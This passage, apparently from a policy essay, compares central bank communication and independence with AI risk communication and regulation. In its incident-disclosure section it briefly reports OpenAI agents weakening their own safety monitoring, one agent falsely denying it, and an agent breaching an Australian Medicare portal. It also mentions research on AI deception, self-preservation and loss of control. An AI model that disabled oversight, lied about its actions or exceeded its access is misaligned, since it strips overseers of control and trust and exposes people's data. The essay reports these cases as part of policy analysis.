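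None of these tools works especially well with the public. Amaral and colleagues surveyed 12 central banks, and all of them found it difficult to communicate uncertainty. Most found the public harder to reach than investors, and many said audiences focus on the single most likely number and ignore the range around it.

### What changes people's expectations

*Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber, 2022) provides the best evidence on simple messages. It reports a randomised trial that surveyed nearly 20,000 Americans in 2018, when inflation was 2.3 per cent. Fewer than a fifth of those asked knew that the Federal Reserve was aiming for 2 per cent, and almost 40 per cent thought its target was 10 per cent or more.

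The researchers divided people at random into nine equal groups. One group received no information. Another was told that the US population had grown by 2 per cent in three years, an irrelevant fact included to test whether people were merely repeating a number they had just seen. Each of the other seven received a piece of economic news, ranging from a single statistic to the Federal Reserve's full statement after its latest meeting. Everyone then gave a new forecast for inflation over the next year.

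People who read one simple figure (recent inflation, the 2 per cent target or the Federal Reserve's forecast) lowered their inflation expectations by 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points compared with the group that received nothing. The full statement lowered them by about 1.2 points, so its extra detail made almost no difference. A *USA Today* article about the same meeting had half the effect. The article's content differed from the statement's, but respondents also rated newspapers as less credible than social media or their friends and family, and the researchers think this distrust explains most of the gap.

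More than half of the effect had faded after three months, and all of it after six. Before then, it influenced spending. People whose expectations rose spent more each month but bought fewer cars and other large items.

Two related studies found that the public responds to only a narrow range of central bank news. *Forward Guidance and Household Expectations*, by Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues, tested 22 messages on more than 25,000 people. News about interest rates this year and next had a strong effect, but news about later years added nothing. *Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations*, by Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues, found that after the Federal Reserve changed its overall strategy in August 2020, the share of people who had heard any news about monetary policy rose slightly for a few days. Those who had heard such news were no better than others at identifying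 the new strategy.

Nobody has run the same trials on warnings about AI, so any lesson for AI is an inference. A company's long risk report would probably change people's beliefs no more than one sentence from it, so whoever picks the sentence would have great influence. The effect of a single dramatic warning would probably fade within months unless somebody repeated it. The researchers gave people only true statistics, so the results do not show whether people would resist a baseless number. This limit matters even more for AI because the Federal Reserve has chosen its "2 per cent" target and can act on it, which lets it use the number as a slogan, but no figure for AI risk has that status.

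### A dot plot without common axes

Published estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe look a little like the Federal Reserve's dot plot, because each one is an expert's personal judgement. But the officials who contribute to the dot plot all forecast the same interest rate for the same dates, while AI experts answer different questions from one another.

Forbes Australia reported in *‘Sock puppets’* (November 2026) that Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI systems from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of experts and of "superforecasters" with strong records in prediction contests, published a much calmer-sounding result in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

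| Who | Estimate | What it refers to | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | "High risk" | An AI takeover | Within three years |
| AI Futures Project | 75 per cent | Catastrophe | If companies go at full speed |
| AI researchers in surveys | Medians of 5 to 10 per cent | Human extinction or something comparably bad | Usually no deadline |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Median year of 2050 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | If it happens this century |
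| The institute's superforecasters | Median year of 2047 | The same | The same |

Christiano and the panel probably disagree, since a takeover by 2029 would seem to need AI far more capable than the panel's median expert expects by then. But their statements do not strictly conflict, because an expert whose median is 2050 might still see a 10 per cent chance of reaching the milestone before 2030. A published median does not show that chance, just as a dot on the Fed's dot plot does not show how uncertain the official is. The panel also answered in April and May, before half a year of rapid progress.

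The choice of period changes how a risk sounds. The AI Futures Project proposes 1 per cent a month as a cap for one company. At a constant 1 per cent a month, the risk over three years is about 30 per cent, which many people would call high. People also differ on what "high" means. For human extinction, some would call 5 per cent high, while others would take the word to mean more likely than not.

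A third kind of statement grades the evidence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They explain that this phrase describes the quality of the evidence and gives no probability, though many readers will take it to mean "unlikely". Most studies used artificial settings, and none earned the top mark for closeness to real use. Responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically, so the grade could stay low even if the danger were great.

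The review also covers only models available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence that models understand their own situation as "weakly implausible", but the UK AI Security Institute has since found that newer models' outputs more often mention being in a test. The United Nations' climate panel avoids some of this confusion by rating the likelihood of an outcome and the quality of the evidence on separate scales.

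AI forecasters could copy the useful part of the Federal Reserve's dot plot by agreeing on one definition of the outcome, one set of dates and one assumption about regulation, and by giving ranges. They would still lack the feedback a central bank gets from seeing how its forecasts turn out. Others could score their forecasts of nearer events, such as when a model will pass a named test, but skill at those may not carry over to forecasting AI risk.

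### The gap between AI company staff and the public

On 16 October 2026 Anthropic published surveys of its staff and of US adults in *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff who responded, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

In the inflation trials, people were wrong about a present fact, and a short message corrected them. Anthropic's surveys suggest that demonstrations of current models would do little to close the gap between its staff and the public, because the two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve. It is also unclear which group should correct the other. Staff can see unreleased models, but they chose to work at a company whose value depends on rapid progress, and the enthusiasts among them may have been more likely to respond. The public's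 forecast cannot be checked until 2030.

### Publishing bad news

Incidents are easier to report than probabilities because they have already happened. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), ABC News reported two more recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, a useful admission that a company concerned only with its image would have left out.

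In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) quotes the prime minister, who thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Some of the delay may have been the time it took to detect the breach. Still, three months is very long by the standard of European data-protection law, which normally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator once it knows of a serious breach of personal data.

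Reports of incidents also need to include the total number of agent tasks, since nineteen cases would be alarming in a thousand tasks but reassuring in a billion. OpenAI also chose which cases to publish. A central bank's forecast errors are easier to interpret because it publishes every forecast.

Cryptography poses a harder problem, since the news itself could do damage. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. One described a new attack. A panel of cryptographers, in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, found that the attack did not break the US standards but expected it to improve. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about weaknesses they found in cryptography now in use but have not published them. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent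 advances in cryptography*, of 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They see no immediate threat to the public.

### Speaking about an outcome one does not control

In November, the Bank of England forecast that inflation would reach about 5 per cent by mid-2027. The same day, it raised its interest rate and explained how it would bring inflation back to 2 per cent. The public heard about both the problem and the response from the institution responsible for acting on it.

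An AI company controls only its own models. If three companies each create a catastrophe risk of 1 per cent a month and one of them halves its share, the total falls only from 3 per cent to 2.5. When the head of that company warns the public about the total, he or she is mostly forecasting what rivals and governments will do. Central bankers call this kind of forecast Delphic forward guidance. The warning remains Delphic even when the company can make firm promises about its own safeguards.

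Central banks also benefit from being believed, because expecting 2 per cent inflation helps to produce it. Confidence that AI is safe does not make it safer and may make people careless. A warning about AI helps only if somebody acts on it, and if they prevent the harm, the warning will look mistaken. The Bank of England partly solves this problem by publishing the assumptions behind each forecast, so that readers can later see which ones failed. An AI company could likewise publish two risk estimates, one assuming that rivals and laws stay as they are, and the other assuming a specified change, such as a shared waiting period before new models help with research.

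### Warnings from a company with something to sell

A central bank doesn't gain business by warning about inflation, and its officials don't profit from the danger they describe. They do have other interests, such as avoiding embarrassment, and officials in Australia left out useful caveats because they wanted a clear message.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating for hacking was a safety warning and also a good advertisement for the version it later offered to security teams. A company may gain from exaggerating its models' power and playing down their misbehaviour, and it may want regulation that burdens its competitors. These incentives alone do not justify dismissing Christiano's warning, since a convenient claim can still be true, but listeners have good reason to discount what a company says about its own product.

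The public should discount a company's statements about AI risk least when those statements hurt the company. Admitting that an agent lied about disabling its monitoring, for example, invites lawsuits and attracts few customers. The UK AI Security Institute is better placed than the companies to report on what models can do because it sells none, and it has also published an account of an incident it caused.

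### How much to disclose

Central banks know that bad news can cause the harm it describes. In September 2007, the BBC reported that the Bank of England was rescuing the mortgage lender Northern Rock, and depositors queued to withdraw their savings until the government guaranteed the deposits. A year later the Bank secretly lent more than £60 billion to two larger banks, and disclosed the loans only in November 2009, after the danger had passed.

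Fear of causing alarm is a weaker reason for secrecy about most AI incidents than about troubled banks. Depositors can bring down a bank by withdrawing their money, but public alarm cannot make a misbehaving AI agent more dangerous. Disclosure could cause a political backlash, though late discovery seems likely to make it worse, as in Australia. The comparison with a bank run is closer for cryptography, because a vague rumour that payments are insecure could cause losses before anyone exploits a flaw.

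The public can also become complacent. People who hear about dozens of harmless incidents may conclude that AI incidents are always harmless, and people who hear repeated forecasts of disaster may stop listening when none arrives. Saying nothing has the same effect, because people then assume that nothing has gone wrong. Regularly publishing all incidents, with their severity and the number of tasks AI systems performed, would at least let outsiders see whether the incident rate was rising.

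The concern about attackers justifies withholding methods for a time. Security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw privately, then publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not it has been fixed. A 90-day limit would be reckless for the cryptography used by banks and governments, which takes years to replace. Withholding methods indefinitely is also risky. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), supports careful disclosure but warns that nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies.

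The public currently has only the companies' assurance that the unpublished weaknesses are no immediate threat. A panel like the one that assessed the lattice papers could examine the weaknesses in confidence and publish its conclusions without revealing the methods. American supervisors did something similar in 2009, when they published each bank's projected losses but kept its loan files private.

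## What a central bank has that AI policy lacks

American bank supervisors could publish credible stress-test results in 2009 because the law gave them access to every large bank's loan files. Central banks' other tools also depend on powers that legislatures granted in advance. Officials can move in small steps or make promises about next year only if they have a clear goal, control the policy instrument, learn quickly when they are wrong, and keep their jobs when their decisions are unpopular. AI policymakers had few of these advantages in late 2026. The research on these conditions concerns central banks, so the lessons for AI are mostly inferences.

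### A target that anyone can check

Since 2012 the Federal Reserve has defined its legal duty to keep prices stable as inflation of 2 per cent, so anyone can check whether it has succeeded. In the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (October 2026), Warsh acknowledges that inflation has been above the goal for close to six years. In Britain the government sets the target, and the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter if inflation misses it by more than one percentage point.

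No US law sets a goal of this kind for AI. But central banks also try to prevent financial crises, and they have no numerical target for that either. Carolyn Wilkins of Princeton University made this point at a May 2026 conference summarised by the Hoover Institution (2026). Success means that no crisis happens, so people see the policy's costs but can only imagine its benefits. A regulator who delayed a dangerous AI model would have the same trouble proving that the delay was worthwhile.

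A vague goal also makes it easier for a regulator to expand its role. At the same conference, Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics argued that the European Central Bank (ECB) has used "financial stability" and similar reasons to expand into supporting governments' debts and fighting climate change, and that the European Parliament has failed to restrain it. The ECB has a numerical inflation target. An AI regulator with no such number and a duty to prevent catastrophe could justify even more expansion, since almost any powerful model might contribute to a catastrophe.

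### Who controls the instrument

The Federal Reserve can set the overnight rate because it is the only supplier of reserves, the money banks use to pay one another. It pays interest on reserves, so a bank has little reason to lend them to another bank for less. In AI policy, several bodies each control part of a decision.

| Who | What they could decide in late 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | When to train and release a model, and with what safeguards | Rivals may not do the same |
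| US president and Commerce Department | Export controls on a particular model | Improvised case by case |
| California, New York and Illinois | What developers must disclose | No control over the pace of development |
| European Union | Duties for models sold in Europe | Little hold over models that companies use only internally elsewhere |
| China | The pace of Chinese developers | No control over American ones |

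The US government has acted on AI without a settled procedure. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026).

The White House accord of 29 September relies on the companies' cooperation. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, its main elements are independent audits and stronger internal controls. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, with January dates for control standards and board reviews.

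Congress was considering bills that came closer to a policy instrument. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release, while the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing office, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. That power resembles a central bank's control of interest rates more than anything in current law does, although CAISI would first have to measure capability growth.

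### Regular data and regular meetings

US statisticians publish inflation and unemployment figures every month, and the Federal Open Market Committee meets eight times a year. One of its 2027 meetings will discuss long-term strategy without a vote on interest rates, and Warsh expects two such meetings in 2028. Frequent meetings let the committee reverse a small mistake within weeks, though they don't guarantee good decisions, as six years of high inflation show. The committee can usually repair large mistakes too, whereas nobody could repair a permanent loss of control over AI. Repairing a large mistake can still do serious harm. To end the inflation of the 1970s, the committee raised interest rates so far that unemployment reached 10.8 per cent in 1982.

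AI regulators have no monthly figures to discuss. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that no public or private institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026) criticises OpenAI's June proposal for federal rules for explaining in detail how federal law would override state law while giving much less detail on how to measure risk, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessments.

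Even under the SAFE AI Act, most measures would not take effect for 18 months, though emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost at once. In Gan's model, the critical stretch of AI development at full speed also lasts 18 months. The Federal Reserve meets about a dozen times in that period.

### Why delegate to someone more cautious

Governments face an obvious temptation to cut interest rates before an election. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff gave a reason to delegate monetary policy even when the government is honest. Suppose

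x = π − πᵉ − u

where x is the output gap, π is inflation measured from its target, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The shock u, such as a jump in oil prices, reduces output unless the bank accepts more inflation. Society's loss is

π² + (x − 1)²

so society would like output to be 1 per cent above normal. This creates the temptation that Kydland and Prescott described, so on average inflation is too high and output is no better than normal.

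Now let the government appoint an official who gives the output term a weight of w instead of 1. Working out what people will expect of her gives

π = w + wu/(1 + w) and x = −u/(1 + w)

The table assumes that shocks have a standard deviation of 2.

| Official's weight on output | Average inflation above target | Standard deviation of output | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as society's | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
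| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Society does better with a central banker who cares half as much about output as society does, because people then expect less inflation. It does worst with one who ignores output altogether, because she never cushions a shock. Rogoff concluded that the central banker should be more averse to inflation than society is, but should still give some weight to output.

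An AI version of this argument would call for a regulator who fears catastrophe more than the government does. Once a company has spent billions on a finished model, a government may prefer to allow its release. Companies that expect this will build the model, much as people in Kydland and Prescott's example build on the flood plain. A stricter regulator would make the threat to block a release more believable. She could also be too strict, and this would be harder to notice than in a central bank. High unemployment shows up in monthly figures, but nobody can count the medicines that a blocked model would have helped to discover.

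### Does independence lower inflation?

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3 per cent inflation from 1955 to 1988. New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent, averaged about 8 per cent. Inflation was also more variable where politicians controlled the bank. Alesina and Summers found little sign that independence affected growth or unemployment, so low inflation did not seem to harm either.

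The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* reviews the objections to studies linking central bank independence to low inflation. A public that hates inflation may produce both an independent bank and low inflation, in which case copying the bank's statute would achieve little. Researchers also have to turn legal texts into scores, and some combine periods of fixed and floating exchange rates, although a bank defending a fixed exchange rate has little freedom to choose its inflation rate. Cargill (1996) found in *The Statistical Relationship Between Inflation and Independence of the Central Bank* that the correlation was not statistically robust. His counterexamples were Japan, whose central bank had little formal independence but a good record on inflation, and the United States, whose central bank had more independence and a worse record.

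Later work suggests that central bank independence matters more in some countries than in others. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation*, independence explains much more of the fall in inflation after the 1980s in emerging and developing economies than in advanced ones. In *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) found that reforms worked best in countries with moderate limits on their rulers' power. Countries with strong limits already had fairly good policy, and rulers who faced weak limits ignored the reforms. This suggests that a well-drafted statute may not be enough by itself to protect an AI regulator.

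Thomas Drechsel of the University of Maryland, who spoke at the Hoover conference, measured pressure on the bank more directly by counting contacts in presidents' calendars. Richard Nixon met his Federal Reserve chair, Arthur Burns, 160 times, while Bill Clinton met Federal Reserve officials six times. More frequent contact preceded higher inflation, even after Drechsel controlled for inflation at the time, though presidents may also call more often when they expect trouble. Edward Nelson, a Federal Reserve economist, doubted the familiar claim that Nixon pushed Burns into keeping rates low before the 1972 election, because Burns himself believed that price controls would hold inflation down.

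### Pressure on the Federal Reserve

During 2025 President Trump demanded lower interest rates and repeatedly threatened to fire then Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell and governor Lisa Cook (Axios, *What the Supreme Court has said*, 2025). That August he tried to remove Cook over alleged misstatements in mortgage documents, which she called a "manufactured pretext".

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a 1935 precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter*, allowing presidents to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, it treated the Federal Reserve as an exception and kept Governor Lisa Cook in office for now (both rulings are explained in DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence*, 2026). A president could still remove a governor by establishing legal cause more carefully, according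 to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026). Trump said he had lost only on procedure and promised to act again (Fox Business, *Supreme Court rules on Trump's attempt to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook*).

The Federal Reserve's decisions have not followed Trump's wishes so far. Its rate-setting committee raised its rate in September 2026 under Warsh, whom Trump chose. David Wilcox of the Peterson Institute warned at Hoover of a less visible weakness. The Fed's board can remove the presidents of the regional reserve banks, who also vote on rates, and the law protects them less strictly than it protects governors. A U.S. president who appointed enough governors might use them to remove dissenters.

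Some critics think the Federal Reserve already has too much independence. Katz and Miran (2024) argued that this independence gives officials power without accountability, and proposed restructuring the Fed to restore democratic control. Miran joined the Fed's board in 2025.

A new AI agency could not expect the Federal Reserve's protection from political control. All three bills before Congress put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose head the president can dismiss. Thomas concludes that any federal AI supervisor will now follow the party in power, wherever Congress puts it.

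### When caution hands the lead to a rival

The Federal Reserve can raise interest rates without a competitor issuing dollars in its place. People can switch to other currencies, and Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley told the Hoover conference that the dollar's share of the world's foreign exchange reserves fell from 72 per cent in 2001 to 56 per cent in 2025. But this competition mostly rewards caution, because savers prefer money that keeps its value, whereas competition between AI companies tends to reward speed, at least until an accident.

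An invented example shows the difference. Two companies can each slow down for safety or race ahead. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, after allowing for the risk of an accident.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 6 | 1 |
| Company races | 8 | 3 |

Each company gets 2 more by racing than by slowing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 3 each. If both slowed, they would get 6 each. A central bank with no rival would choose the 6. A fine of a little over 2 for racing would make both companies slow, provided that both are subject to it. If the rival is abroad and pays no fine, the home company slows, the rival races, and the home company's outcome falls from 3 to 1. A government that cared only about its own company would not impose the fine.

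Some critics of Amodei in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) fear this outcome for the United States. A DMV is an American driving licence office, known for slow bureaucracy. The example overstates their case, because a company with a comfortable lead can slow down for a while and still stay ahead.

### Coordination without a treaty

Bank supervisors also face foreign competition. A bank that may operate with less capital can lend more cheaply, so a country with strict rules risks losing business to one with lax rules. Supervisors have limited this problem without a treaty, through the Basel Committee, which sets capital standards, and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the whole financial system. Neither body has legal power over any country.

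In a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), the legal scholar Christina Skinner explains that members of the Basel Committee promise to put its standards into national law, then review one another's compliance and publicly embarrass those who fall short. Market access also helped. In 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a joint capital standard, which they could have applied to foreign banks operating in their markets. Japan, whose banks held less capital, joined the wider Basel agreement the following year.

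Thomas's plan for AI would use access to the American market in a similar way. Cloud companies could offer a foreign model only after a US body had certified it. He admits this would work better for businesses than for individuals, who can get around the blocks.

The system has weaknesses that would matter more for AI. Supervisors founded the Basel Committee in 1974 and took 14 years to agree on a common capital ratio. They completed the rules that followed the 2008 crisis in 2017, and eight years later the United States had still not put the last of them into force. AI regulators have no comparable ratio to negotiate over. Skinner also questions the legitimacy of these bodies, which unelected officials created and national legislatures never authorised, and criticises their lack of transparency.

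China belongs to both the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, but governments set up an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024 without it. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, to spot dangers from AI and coordinate the response. The consultancy's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) argued that such governance could sit "above" geopolitics. This seems optimistic, because governments rarely see a foreign banking crisis as a strategic gain, but many see AI as a source of power over rivals. Eurasia Group itself wanted a separate arms-control regime between the United States and China.

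The Financial Stability Board (2026) has begun to take an interest in AI itself. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, asked the G20 countries to support the safe release of frontier models, mainly because of the risk of cyberattacks. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports his warning that many countries lack effective procedures for managing development and release. But the board's members are financial authorities, and most have no power over AI developers.

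*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft text for a treaty that would go further, postponing superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. The treaty would require the United States to give up its lead in a technology it considers vital, whereas Basel only requires countries to make their banks safer. The treaty would also need far more intrusive inspection than Basel does.

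### An AI regulator on financial lines

Journalists were discussing a "Federal Reserve for AI" by June 2023 (Marketplace, *What if we had something like the Federal Reserve for AI?*, 2023). The version that attracted support in 2026 was instead modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Google and Demis Hassabis backed the idea. In July, Claims Journal (2026) carried a report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for such a body, which would report to the SEC. A draft executive order then circulated within the administration but had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

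Thomas, who proposed an AI version in April, argues that a private body could pay engineers about $1 million a year, write rules faster than a government agency, and have a board the president cannot dismiss. A levy on computing providers would fund it, so no single AI company could threaten its budget. The supervising agency could set a deadline for a new rule and write the rule itself if the body failed to act.

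Regulatory capture is the obvious danger, because companies would help write the rules that bind them. Thomas proposes a board on which independent members outnumber industry members by two or three. New independent members would need majority support from both groups, which would exclude people controlled by industry but could also exclude anyone the companies found too strict. The problem is worse than in finance because a few AI developers could coordinate far more easily than 3,000 brokers, though Thomas expects the developers to want their rivals inspected.

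He would start by admitting any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations, and let the supervisor change the test later. The test applies to companies, so Anthropic could not avoid inclusion by training most of its models below the threshold. A newcomer with very efficient methods might never reach the threshold, but the supervisor could designate it individually.

A well-balanced board would still face the objection that it lacks legitimacy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told the Senate's leaders in September that "the government, not AI companies" should set binding standards, with mandatory independent audits. Thomas would require government approval for every rule, partly because courts do not let private bodies make law alone. But that approval would come from an agency under the president's control, which would reduce the independence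 that made the private body attractive.

Amodei prefers a public agency, and in his June essay he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed mandatory testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted a US-led body that could restrict access to dangerous models, but disagreed about whether the government should be the sole final judge. The FAA can ground an aircraft after a crash and learn from the wreckage, but an AI regulator would have to act before the first catastrophe, using evidence that the companies mostly hold.
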